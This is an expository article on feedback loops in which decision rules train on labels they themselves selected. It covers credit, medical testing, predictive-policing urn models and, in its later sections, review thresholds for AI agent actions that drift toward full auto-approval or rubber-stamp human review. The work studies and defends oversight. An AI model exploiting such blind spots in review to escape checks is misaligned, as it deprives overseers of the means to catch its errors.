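# Runaway feedback loops when review policies train on their own selected labels

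## How a decision rule selects the labels it learns from

A review policy is a rule for choosing which cases a person checks. Banks, hospitals, tax offices and online platforms need such rules because they cannot check every case closely, and they often base the choice on a statistical model that estimates how risky each case is. The model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels. In many settings, though, an outcome becomes known only if somebody checked the case, accepted it or showed it to a user. The rule that selects the cases therefore also determines which labels its next version can learn from.

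The name for such data comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), whose main example was bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that defendant, so the recorded outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. Medical statisticians had met the same problem earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias", where estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong if they are based only on the patients selected for the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds selective labels in child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

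### The loop in four steps

In lending the loop runs as follows.

1. The lender's model gives each applicant a risk score, *s*, a number that is higher the more likely the applicant is to default.
2. The lender grants the loan if the score falls below a cut-off and refuses it otherwise.
3. Over the following months the lender sees which borrowers repay. It sees nothing about the people it refused, because they have no loan to repay.
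4. The lender adds the new outcomes to its data, refits the model and goes back to scoring.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, compare the decision to a gate that lets a case and its outcome into the training data only if the decision was positive. They note that retraining would not form this kind of loop if outcomes were observed regardless of the decision.

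Approving the actions of AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands) has the same structure. Here the risk score estimates how likely an action is to be an error. The operator sets a review threshold, τ, and a person reviews every action that scores at or above it. Actions that score below τ are auto-approved, meaning they proceed without review. Raising τ means fewer reviews. The reviewers' verdicts become labels, which the operator uses to refit the score or move τ. An auto-approved action normally produces no verdict, although some errors are discovered later when something breaks.

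Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 2,000 of them score above τ, a review share (*r*) of 20%. The reviewers catch 200 errors, so found errors are 2% of all actions. Another 160 errors are among the 8,000 auto-approved actions, so missed errors are 1.6% of all actions. The true error rate is 3.6%, but the operator knows only about the 200 errors the reviewers caught.

A lender sees outcomes only for the cases it considers safe, so it can discover that it was too generous but has no direct way to discover that it was too strict. The corrections it makes therefore tend to make it stricter. A review policy yields outcomes only for the cases that look risky, so the operator can discover needless reviews but not missed errors, and corrections tend to make the policy laxer.

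### Lock-in and runaway feedback

Lock-in occurs when a wrong estimate persists because the policy no longer collects the data that would correct it. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a bank using the distribution of American FICO credit scores, where higher scores mean safer borrowers. The bank makes money if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It first lends only above a fixed score, fits a logistic regression (a standard curve for probabilities) to the repayment data, and then lends wherever the fitted chance of repayment exceeds 70%. With 10,000 sampled scores per run, starting cut-offs of 650 or higher led to essentially useless lending rules. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the bank had fitted its curve only to high scores and had to extrapolate to lower ones.

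They also proved a more general result. If a bank starts out stricter than it should be, and its updates never accept a type of applicant whom the previous rule refused, it never reaches the best rule. The condition on the updates is hard to meet. Kilbertus and colleagues show that it holds for learning methods that change only in response to errors on their training data, once those errors reach zero, but repayment is noisy enough that a simple model will seldom reach zero errors.

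Runaway feedback is a loop in which each update pushes the policy further in the direction it was already moving. Police patrols that follow the records of earlier patrols are the best-known candidate, and a review threshold that climbs towards full auto-approval would be another. A runaway loop can, but need not, end in lock-in, since an operator who reviews nothing gets no more labels. Pagan and colleagues point out that a reinforcing loop can settle when something in the system saturates, so they prefer to ask where a loop settles and whether that outcome is desirable.

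### Unseen outcomes and altered outcomes

A decision can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that considers an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. The bank's records are complete, but its decisions have changed the outcomes being recorded. With selective labels, some outcomes are missing from the records, even if the decisions changed none of them. Checking some cases at random corrects for the missing outcomes, but it does not stop a high interest rate from making default more likely.

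The terms in this area are easy to confuse. Pagan and colleagues call the loop through selected labels an "ML model feedback loop" and the performative loop an "outcome feedback loop". They use "sampling feedback loop" for a third kind, in which decisions change who takes part at all, as when non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant that keeps misunderstanding them.

Both effects can occur together, since a patrol may deter crime as well as record it. But *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a small example to show that selection can do damage even when behaviour doesn't change. In the example, 90% of the population belong to one group and 10% to another, and everyone has a positive outcome. The model has a single parameter, which raises the small group's score only by lowering the large group's. The model treats the groups alike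 when fitted to everyone, but when fitted only to people whom an earlier version accepted, all of them from the small group, it favours that group as much as the parameter allows. The model is deliberately restrictive, and a sensible analyst would choose a more flexible one, but nobody in the example reacts to the model, so the whole error comes from the missing labels. The result also matters for earlier theory, because Perdomo and colleagues' proof that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions assumes that the decision-maker sees every outcome.

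### What to do with an unchecked case

Whoever refits the model must choose how to handle the cases that have no label. The usual choices are to leave them out, count them as clean, or guess their labels.

Leaving out the unchecked cases gives an error rate of 200 in 2,000 for the agent above, or 10%, nearly three times the true rate. The mistake can be smaller for a model that predicts errors from the features of a case, provided that checked and unchecked cases with the same recorded features have the same chance of error. Statisticians then call the labels "missing at random". According to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), this condition holds if a lender has always followed its scorecard, but not if staff overrode the scorecard because of something outside the model's data, such as a court judgment against the applicant. Where it holds, they add, a logistic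 regression needs no correction in training. Even then, predictions can be wrong outside the range of the data. The bank in the FICO example selected on the score alone, but its curve still misled it because it had the wrong shape outside that range. Kozodoi and colleagues also warn that testing a scorecard only on accepted applicants will overstate its performance, because those are the applicants it rated safest.

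Counting unchecked cases as clean leaves out the 160 missed errors and gives 200 errors in 10,000 actions, or 2%. This treatment is common in medicine. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, found that researchers often label untested patients as free of the disease, because a model built only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction who get tests. They describe how this can create a loop. Doctors test one group less than its risk warrants, its undetected illness is recorded as health, the model underestimates the group's risk, and doctors who follow the model go on testing it too little. They also prove that unequal testing opens no gap in the model's accuracy between two groups with the same features and the same risks, though they doubt that real patient groups are so alike. Of the three treatments, this one looks the most likely to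 feed a runaway loop, because it adds false "safe" labels to the cases nobody checks. An approval log that records every uncontested agent action as a success works the same way.

Filling in missing outcomes with guesses has a long history in credit, where it is called reject inference. In the simplest version, a model trained on accepted applicants labels the refused ones, which risks copying the model's errors into its own training data. Another version, parcelling, assumes that refused applicants default more often than accepted ones with similar scores, and the lender decides how much more. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, used expert decisions instead. In data on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, they identified cases that call workers had an estimated chance below 5% of passing on for investigation,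 and treated the workers' decision as the true outcome. This is reasonable when experts agree because they are right, but the paper leaves the problem of shared misconceptions among experts to future work.

The recorded labels cannot rule out any guess about the error rate among the 8,000 auto-approved actions. If 1% of those actions are errors, the overall rate is 2.8%; if 5% are, it is 6%. Without further assumptions, any overall rate from 2% to 82% is consistent with what the reviewers saw. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, derive ranges of this sort for the accuracy and fairness of algorithms. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) concludes that when unrecorded factors drove the selection in credit data, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement and the resulting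 model cannot be tested. Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference because their data included loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that it had only modest potential to improve scorecards. Correcting the evaluation helped more. They estimated that profit rose by about 8% when a lender used their corrected estimates to choose how many applicants to accept.

### Weighting by the chance of being seen

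In a random audit, reviewers check a random sample of auto-approved cases, chosen at a known rate that does not depend on the score. This is a form of exploration, which means sometimes making a decision the current model does not favour in order to learn its outcome. Audits let the operator use inverse-probability weighting, in which each observed case is weighted by one divided by its probability of being observed.

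Let the operator audit one in twenty of the 8,000 auto-approved actions. That makes 400 audits, and at the true rate they turn up about 8 errors. A raw count over all labelled actions gives 208 errors in 2,400, or 8.7%. For the weighted count, each of the 2,000 reviewed actions had a chance of 1 and keeps a weight of 1, while each audited action had a chance of 1/20 and gets a weight of 20:

(200 × 1 + 8 × 20) / (2,000 × 1 + 400 × 20) = 360 / 10,000 = 3.6%

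The weighted count recovers the true rate, but it is noisier than it looks. The count of 8 audited errors will typically vary by about 3 in either direction by chance, and since each represents 20 errors, the estimate moves by more than half a percentage point.

Without the audits, an action below τ has no chance of being observed, so its weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. The calculation may still run without an error message. All the labelled actions have a weight of 1, so the formula returns 10% if the operator divides by the number of labelled actions, which is the same as leaving the unlabelled ones out. It returns 2% if the operator divides by the number of all actions, which is the same as counting the unlabelled ones as clean.

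The missing requirement is positivity, which means that every case must have a nonzero chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels rarely satisfy it, because the cases people find easiest to decide are often the ones whose outcomes are never observed. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, and reweighting the data on released defendants can't show how those ineligible would have behaved if released. Reweighting also requires that the chance of observing an outcome depend only on recorded information. Operators who run random audits have less to worry about here, because they set the audit rate themselves and don't have to reconstruct it from old decisions.

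Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy "exploring" if it gives every kind of case a chance of a positive decision, and they prove that data from such a policy are enough in principle to find the best rule. The chance can be small, and it doesn't have to come from a random draw. Accepting every *n*-th applicant would also work, as long as the order of arrival is unrelated to risk.

### What each kind of evidence can show

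The theorem about the over-strict bank is proved without data and holds for any system that meets its conditions. A bank that found the best rule would not refute it, because that bank's updates would not have met the conditions. Whether real lenders or agent operators update their rules in a way that meets them is an empirical question.

The programmer of a simulation knows every outcome, including those hidden from the simulated policy, and can therefore measure exactly how far the policy drifts, which nobody running a deployed system can do. But the programmer also chose the starting point, the update rule and the noise, so a dramatic result may come more from those choices than from real conditions.

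Records of deployed systems come from real decisions, including the overrides and outside information that models omit. Their weakness is that the data for judging a decision system were collected under that same system, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. If the number of errors found falls over a year, errors may have become rarer, or the policy may have stopped selecting the cases that contain them. The review log would be the same either way.

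Randomised field studies can tell these apart because they produce labels for cases that the rule would have left unlabelled. They cost money, in bad loans or reviewers' hours, and their results describe one population at one time. A single round of random checks measures how much a policy misses at that time, which is not evidence of a feedback loop by itself. Detecting a loop requires repeating the random checks through several updates to see whether the policy misses more over time.

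## Theory: why patrols sent by past counts do not learn crime rates

Suppose a police force sends more patrols to the areas where it has recorded more crime, and adds whatever those patrols find to its records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved that in a simple model, the records do not settle on the true pattern of crime as they accumulate. The model is small enough to work through by hand, which helps to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of how the force keeps its records.

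### One officer, two areas and an urn

The model is an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the best-known version in 1923 as a simple model of a contagious disease, according to *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010). Someone draws a ball from an urn of white and black balls, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats, so each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time.

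The policing version has two areas, A and B, and one officer. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows the area.

1. The officer draws a ball at random and patrols the area it stands for. If 60 of the 100 balls belong to A, the chance of a visit to A is 60%.
2. In that area the officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. The drawn ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovered an incident, the force adds a new ball for that area.

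A replacement matrix lists how many balls each kind of draw adds on average. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B it looks like this:

| Officer goes to | Balls added for A | Balls added for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.11 |

The zeros are where selective labels enter the model, because crime in the area without the officer leaves no record.

### Where the patrols end up

Let *x* be A's share of the balls, which is also the chance that the officer goes there. Renlund writes the change in *x* at each draw as a drift plus noise, both divided by the number of balls in the urn. For this matrix the drift is

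(crime rate of A − crime rate of B) × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If the two crime rates are equal, the drift is zero at every value of *x*, so nothing pulls the share towards one half or any other value. The share still settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, but it settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. When each discovery adds one ball, the distribution's two parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with 6 balls for A and 4 for the other area, A's final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

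A longer history makes the problem worse. If the urn starts with 600 balls for A and 400 for the other area, A's final share again averages 60%, but the typical deviation is only about 1.5 percentage points, so the urn almost always ends close to its starting split. If the force had recorded 600 incidents in A only because it used to patrol there more, later records would reproduce that imbalance, although both areas have the same amount of crime. The initial imbalance is locked in, but it doesn't run away, because A's share stays the same on average.

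With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the drift in A's share of patrols is negative whenever that share is strictly between 0 and 1. A's share therefore goes to zero and all patrols end up in B, whatever the starting counts. B does have more crime, but only 52.4% of the total, so the error is in the size of B's share.

How bad it is to send every patrol to B depends on what the patrols are for. If the goal is for a single officer to discover as many incidents as possible, the officer should always go to B. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) point out that Ensign and colleagues implicitly treat an allocation as fair if patrols are proportional to crime. They prefer a standard under which a person who commits a crime has the same chance of being caught in every district. An urn that sends every patrol to B fails both standards, and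 the failure doesn't show in its records because nearly all new incidents come from B.

### Adding the crimes that residents report

Police records include both discovered incidents, which are recorded only because an officer was present, and reported incidents, which residents call in. A resident can report a crime in A while the officer is in B, so the matrix no longer has zeros.

For two areas of Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues used crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82. Call the busier area A. Suppose that residents report crime at those rates every day, that the officer discovers crime at the same rate in whichever area the visit falls, and that both kinds of incident count equally. The matrix becomes:

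| Officer goes to | Balls added for A | Balls added for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.69 + 3.69 = 7.38 | 2.82 |
| B | 3.69 | 2.82 + 2.82 = 5.64 |

The share stops moving once A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. A receives 3.69 reported incidents a day and 3.69*x* discovered ones, while both areas together receive 6.51 reported incidents and 3.69*x* + 2.82(1 − *x*) discovered ones. Setting A's fraction of the total equal to *x* and rearranging gives

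0.87*x*² + 5.64*x* − 3.69 = 0

The roots are about 0.599 and −7.08. Only the first can be a share of patrols, and the urn converges to it by Renlund's theorem. So A eventually gets 59.9% of the patrols, though its true share of crime is 56.7%. Under the same assumptions, when the two rates are 10% and 11%, B eventually gets 53.6% of the patrols, compared with 100% when the force counts only discovered incidents.

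Reported crime thus shrinks the error without removing it, and the remaining error depends on how much weight the force gives to reports. In the Oakland calculation, A gets 78.9% of patrols if a report counts a tenth as much as a discovery, and 57.0% if it counts ten times as much. A force that ignored its own discoveries would get the true share exactly, provided that residents of both areas report the same fraction of crimes. If residents of A reported half as large a fraction as residents of B, records built on reports alone would put A's share at 39.5%, even without a feedback loop.

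When the crime rates are equal, any amount of reporting is enough to bring patrols to an even split in the limit. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes an urn in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and 1 of the other. The survey notes that many people find it counterintuitive that this urn eventually reaches an even split. This can take a very long time, however.

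### How long the runaway takes

A limit theorem gives what the urn's composition converges to, but not how fast it converges. The derivation below does not come from Ensign and colleagues or any other source, but the power law it reaches is already known in probability theory.

Go back to the urn without reported crime. Let *N*(A) and *N*(B) be the counts and *T* their total. The officer visits A with probability *N*(A)/*T* and adds a ball there 10% of the time, so A's count grows on average by 0.10 × *N*(A)/*T* per visit. As a proportion of its own size it grows by 0.10/*T*. B's count, by the same argument, grows by 0.11/*T* of its own size. Both rates slow down as *T* grows, but one is always 10/11 of the other. The counts behave like two savings accounts with interest rates in the ratio 10 to 11, and so, apart from chance,

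*N*(A) grows in proportion to *N*(B)^(10/11)

The ratio *N*(A)/*N*(B) then shrinks in proportion to *N*(B)^(−1/11). B's count must grow by a factor of 10^11 (100 billion) for the ratio to fall tenfold.

*Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) proves this rigorously. In a two-colour urn of this kind, the count of the colour with the lower rate, divided by the number of draws raised to the power (lower rate / higher rate), converges to a positive random number. The proof treats the urn as a continuous-time process in which the two colours grow independently and exponentially, each at its own rate. The theorem also covers urns that add a random number of balls, as when an officer may or may not find something. The exponent then depends only on the average number of balls added for each colour.

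If each area starts with 100 balls and the officer goes out once a day, B would have about 62% of the patrols after a thousand years, give or take a few percentage points for chance. The starting counts matter just as much. If A starts with 200 balls and B with 100, the limit theorem guarantees that B will eventually dominate, but B's count catches up with A's only after growing 2^11-fold, which takes nearly four million visits. Over any period relevant to a police force, this urn mostly preserves its initial split.

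The ratio falls faster when the areas differ more in crime. If one area has twice the crime of the other, the ratio falls tenfold when the count for the higher-crime area has grown a hundredfold. For the Oakland pair, that count must grow by a factor of about 17,000. The pull toward an even split is very weak in the urn that adds 1,000 balls of one colour and 1 of the other. That urn must grow by a factor of about 10^500 before its distance from an even split falls tenfold. If reports are given equal weight in the Oakland example, the urn needs to grow only about thirtyfold for the gap between its share and 59.9% to shrink to a tenth.

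#### Simulations with forgetting

The urn converges much faster, within 1,000 days, in the simulations in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Those runs start with 609 balls for one area and 379 for the other, and they remove 1% of the balls every day so that old incidents gradually drop out. Discarding old incidents is reasonable for a police force, and it greatly speeds up convergence.

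Removing the same percentage of balls from both areas does not change the ratio between them, but it stops the urn from growing without limit. The urn settles at the size where daily additions balance daily removals, so newly added balls remain influential and the ratio shrinks exponentially instead of by a power law.

Suppose an urn starts with 609 balls for an area with a crime rate of 3.69 and 379 balls for an area with a rate of 2.82, and the force makes one visit a day. The first area's share of patrols starts at 62%. The growth equations, ignoring chance, put that share after 1,000 days at roughly 94% if the force removes 1% of the balls daily, but only about 70% if it removes none. Ensign and colleagues report similar results with and without removal. The long-run share is the same in both cases, but on this calculation patrols approach it more slowly without removal, unless the force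 makes many more visits a day.

Forgetting also makes strict lock-in possible, where patrols never return to an area. In the urn that keeps all its balls, an area's count never falls, and its chance of a visit declines slowly enough that another visit always comes. In the urn that forgets, a neglected area keeps losing balls. Suppose its share is down to 1% and falls by 1% of its current value each day without a visit. The daily chances of a visit then add up to only 1 over the whole future, and the probability that no officer ever returns is about 37%. Because of chance early on, the abandoned area can be the one with more crime.

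So the urn's speed depends heavily on how the force treats old records, and a result for one treatment is weak evidence about another. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which is set in Baltimore, police are likewise spread more evenly on the first day than about a year later.

### Counts and rates per visit

The urn model allocates patrols by incident counts without dividing by the number of visits, which is a simpler defect than feedback. Suppose officers have made 1,000 visits to A and found 100 incidents, and 3,000 visits to B and found 330. Allocating the next patrols in proportion to these counts sends 77% of them to B. The rates per visit are 10% in A and 11% in B, so allocating in proportion to the rates would send 52% to B. Both calculations can use the same log, provided it includes the visits that found no incidents.

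In the urn that keeps all its balls, visits to the less-patrolled area become rarer but never stop, and their total grows without bound. The incidents per visit in each area therefore converge to the true crime rate by the law of large numbers, even while the counts drive the patrols towards B. This patrol policy is "exploring" in the sense that Kilbertus and colleagues used for lending, and its data are good enough to learn the crime rates. The force loses this information because it stores only the counts.

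A force that patrolled in proportion to its estimated rates, and guaranteed every area a small share of patrols, would learn both rates, and its split of patrols would settle close to the proportional one. Without the guaranteed share, an area that yielded nothing on its first few visits would get an estimate of zero and no further visits. Telling a 10% rate from an 11% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 7,500 visits to each area, which is tiny compared with a hundred-billion-fold growth in the records.

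Dividing incidents by visits is not enough if the force always sends its officer to the area with the highest estimate. Suppose the officer visits each area 20 times before the force starts following the estimates. There is a 9.7% chance that the officer finds nothing in the 11% area, and an 88% chance that the officer finds at least one incident in the 10% area. Both happen in about one case in twelve. The 11% area then has an estimate of zero, and the officer never returns to it because the 10% area's estimate can never fall to zero. Less extreme bad luck can have the same effect, so the total risk is higher than one in twelve.

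If the force stores counts and always patrols the area with the highest count, whichever area had more records on the first day gets every patrol from then on, because its count can only rise and the other can't change. The urn model instead chooses areas by drawing balls at random, so it keeps sending patrols to both. Results proved for the urn do not carry over to a patrol plan that covers only the highest-ranked places.

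### Dropping records to undo the patrol pattern

Ensign and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the counting system in place. When an officer discovers an incident, the force sometimes drops the record, and it does so more often in areas that patrols visit more often. With two areas it can keep a discovery in A with probability 1 − *x* and a discovery in B with probability *x*. The chances of a new ball on a given day are then

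for A: *x* × 0.10 × (1 − *x*)

for B: (1 − *x*) × 0.11 × *x*

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) appears in both lines, so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 regardless of where the patrols go, and the urn converges to the true shares.

This is a sampling version of inverse-probability weighting, which gives a discovery in A the weight 1/*x* and a discovery in B the weight 1/(1 − *x*). Multiplying both weights by *x*(1 − *x*) gives 1 − *x* and *x*, the chances of keeping a record from A and B respectively. The force keeps each record with a probability proportional to its weight instead of multiplying the record by that weight. Ensign and colleagues connect the repair to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians use to estimate totals with weights of this kind.

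The repair also reduces the error quickly as records are added. New balls arrive in the right proportion and dilute the old imbalance, so a tenfold increase in the number of balls cuts the error to a tenth. However, the repair discards much of the data. When 90% of patrols go to A, the force keeps one in ten discoveries there and nine in ten in B. If the crime rates are about equal, it throws away 82% of what its officers find. Weighting would use all the records, but much of the estimate would then depend on a few from the rarely visited area.

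Either version works only if the force knows the patrol probabilities and none of them is zero. If the officer always goes to A, then *x* is 1 and the rule discards every discovery, none of which reveals anything about B. The repair also applies only to incidents that patrols discover. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes it as filtering a location's data by the probability that the forecast sent a patrol there, and notes that it suits systems trained on arrest data. Reports from residents do not depend on where the patrol was, so filtering them by the same rule would introduce a bias.

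### What an officer finds on a visit

Both the repair and the rate per visit depend on officers discovering crime at its true rate. If officers are twice as likely to find drug dealing on a street corner as indoors, the estimates converge to what officers find, and an area with street dealing will appear to have twice the crime of an area with the same amount of dealing indoors. More visits make the estimates more precise but do not correct this error. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites a comparison with earthquake forecasting, where the problem hardly arises because seismographs record a tremor wherever it happens.

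Elzayn and colleagues describe two extremes of how officers find offenders. In the first, called random discovery, officers stop people in a district without regard to whether they have done anything. Suppose one district has 100 offenders among 1,000 residents and another has 200 among 10,000. A random stop finds an offender 10% of the time in the first and 2% of the time in the second. The rate per visit would therefore be five times as high in the first district, although the second has twice as many offenders. Ranking the districts this way is correct if "crime rate" means crime per resident, but not if it means crime per district. The urn model does not include population, so it cannot distinguish the two meanings.

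At the other extreme, called precision discovery, officers go straight to offenders, and each officer catches one as long as any remain. With 50 officers in each of two districts, the force finds 50 offenders in each and learns only that each district has at least 50. Statisticians call such observations censored. Dividing discoveries by visits doesn't help, because the number of officers determines the number of discoveries, so the rate is one per officer in both districts.

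Reality lies somewhere between the two, as Elzayn and colleagues say. They studied what a police force can learn in the censored case, assuming that the number of offenders in each district varies from day to day around a fixed but unknown pattern. They call an allocation fair if offenders have an equal chance of being caught in every district. Without further assumptions, any method guaranteed to reach a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn, which is impractical.

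A force can learn crime rates more easily if it knows the general shape of their distribution. Elzayn and colleagues analysed the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events that is fully determined by its average. Under this model, the force can estimate the average even from censored observations, using the fraction of days on which officers run out of offenders. They proved that in this case a force which always uses the fair allocation implied by its current best estimates will converge to the right one, without a separate exploration phase. Crime records from Philadelphia for 2006 to 2016 fitted the Poisson model well, but they covered only crimes reported to the police. A force that sends only a few officers to a district can't check from its own discoveries whether the busiest days there fit the model.

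## Theory: how a review threshold can drift toward full auto-approval

In the urn model, the police force sends out one officer every day. All the patrols may end up in one area, but their number never changes, so new records keep arriving. An operator who approves an AI agent's actions has no fixed number of reviews to do. Auto-approval is meant to save reviewers' time, so when a policy seems to be working, the operator has a reason to review less. Feedback can then shrink the total supply of labels, in the worst case to zero.

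This drift can begin when an operator counts unchecked actions as clean, exempts a group of actions from review after a run of reviews happens to find no problems, or keeps an old threshold after the agent has changed. The examples below use hypothetical rules and figures.

### Counting unchecked actions as clean

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are errors, and the risk score is uninformative, so errors are equally common among reviewed and unreviewed actions. The operator will tolerate an error rate of 1.5%. After each round, the operator estimates the agent's error rate by dividing the errors found by the number of all actions, reviewed or not. The operator then cuts the share of actions reviewed by a fifth if the estimate is below 1.5%, or raises it by a fifth, up to 100%, if the estimate is above 1.5%.

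If 2% of an agent's actions are errors and an operator reviews a share *r* of all actions, the operator finds errors in 2% × *r* of all actions and misses them in 2% × (1 − *r*). An operator who starts by reviewing 60% of actions finds errors in 1.2% of all actions, concludes that the agent is safe enough, and reduces the review share.

| Cuts so far | Review share | Found errors | Missed errors |
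|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.20% | 0.80% |
| 1 | 48% | 0.96% | 1.04% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 0.77% | 1.23% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 0.39% | 1.61% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 0.13% | 1.87% |

After ten rounds, the error rate in the operator's records has fallen by almost 90%, although the agent makes as many errors as before. If the operator instead starts with an 80% review rate, reviewers find a 1.6% error rate, and the operator raises review to 96% and then to 100%. Review stays at 100% because reviewers now find the full 2% error rate.

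The tipping point between the two outcomes is a review share of 75%, where found errors are exactly 1.5% and the operator leaves the share unchanged. If the share is slightly lower, found errors fall below 1.5%, so the operator cuts the share and reviewers find even fewer. If it is slightly higher, the same feedback pushes the share up.

Chance can push a policy across the tipping point. With 10,000 actions per round and 80% of them reviewed, reviewers find 160 errors on average, but the count typically varies by 12 or 13 either way. In about one round in five, the count falls below 150 and the operator cuts review to 64%. Reviewers then find 128 errors on average, and the chance of finding more than 150, which would raise the review share again, is only about one in forty.

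The drift is also fast, unlike the runaway in the urn that keeps all its records, because the operator looks only at the latest round and every cut removes the same proportion. The review share halves about every three rounds. Starting from 60% of 10,000 actions, reviews fall below one per round after 39 cuts. With 5% cuts, the review share would still fall, but it would take about 44 rounds to drop as far as it does in the table's ten rounds.

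#### A better risk score

A useful score ranks more of the errors near the top. Suppose the riskiest share *r* of actions contains a fraction *r*^(1/5) of all errors, so that reviewing the top 10% catches 63% of them. Found errors then reach 1.5% when the review share is 0.75^5, or 23.7%, which is the new tipping point.

An operator who starts at 60% is now above the tipping point and ends up reviewing everything, even though reviewing 60% already caught 90% of the errors. An operator who starts at 20% finds errors at a rate of 1.45% and drifts down. After ten cuts, the review share is 2.1%, found errors are 0.93% and missed errors are 1.07%. The cuts don't stop, but the harm grows more slowly than with the uninformative score because cutting the review share by a fifth lowers found errors by only 4.4%.

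With any score, reviewing fewer actions from the same ranking cannot turn up more errors, provided reviewers are equally careful at every workload. An operator who has found few enough errors to justify one cut in review will therefore, apart from chance, find few enough to justify the next. The tipping point disappears only if the agent's true error rate is 1.5% or lower, and review then falls from any starting point. That drift is harmless by the operator's own standard as long as the error rate stays in that range.

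The loop above occurs only when an operator adjusts the threshold using just the errors that reviewers find. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes choosing a review policy using cases with known answers, freezing it, and then testing it on separate cases. Because all the cases have known answers, an error counts against the policy whether or not the policy would have sent the case to a person. In a trial of 16 agent systems on 750 audits of clinical records, two systems with nearly equal accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to qualify for the same 76% reliability target.

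#### Dividing by reviewed actions

The previous section's distinction between counts and rates per visit applies here too. If the operator divided found errors by reviewed actions, the result under the uninformative score would be 2% at every review share. That is above the tolerance, so the operator would raise the review share from any starting point, and the downward drift would not occur.

Dividing by reviewed actions leads to too much review. With the better score above, reviewing 20% of actions gives a rate of 7.2% among reviewed actions, although the agent's overall rate is 2%. An operator who compared 7.2% with a 1.5% tolerance would end up reviewing everything. An operator who knew the rate was too high, but not by how much, might reasonably go back to dividing by all actions, which brings back the tipping point.

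#### Reviewers who miss errors

The analysis so far assumes that reviewers catch every error they are shown. If they catch only a fraction *d*, the tipping point for an uninformative score moves from 75% to 75%/*d*, which is 83% at 90% detection. Below 75% detection there is no tipping point. For example, reviewers who catch 70% of errors find errors in only 1.4% of actions even when they review every action, so an operator who begins with full review cuts review from the first round onwards.

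*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which people approve actions as a formality and the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy gives it. The paper proposes checking for this by showing reviewers proposals that contain material errors and blocking those proposals from taking effect if approved. The results can be used to estimate *d*. The ordinary review log can't, because a missed error looks the same there as a correct approval.

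Detection may also depend on workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes more likely to miss dangerous actions as the load increases. The paper presents this fatigue effect as an assumption, not a finding from human subjects, and applies the model to 125 agent actions that one author labelled by hand.

Reviewing less normally cannot find more errors, but it can when reviewers get tired. Take an extreme reviewer who catches a fraction 1 − 0.8*r* of the errors shown when the review share is *r*. With the uninformative score, full review finds 0.40%, while a review share of 64% finds 0.62%. The operator's early cuts would therefore be improvements. But the operator would keep cutting past the best point, because found errors never come near 1.5%, and both review and found errors would still fall toward zero.

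### Releasing a group after a clean run

An operator can also go wrong without treating unreviewed actions as clean. Suppose the operator divides risk scores into bands and reviews every action in a band until there is evidence that the band is safe. Each month the operator looks at 50 new reviews from the band and, if all 50 are clean, starts auto-approving actions in that band.

Let the true error rate in one band be 4%. The chance of 50 clean reviews in a row is 0.96^50, or 13%. That may seem an acceptable risk for one test, but a band that fails stays under review and takes the test again. The chance that it passes at least one of twelve monthly tests is

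1 − (1 − 0.13)^12 ≈ 81%

An operator with 20 such bands would release about 16 of them within a year. Each test is valid on its own, but the operator acts on the first lucky result, and a released band produces no later reviews that could show the result was due to chance.

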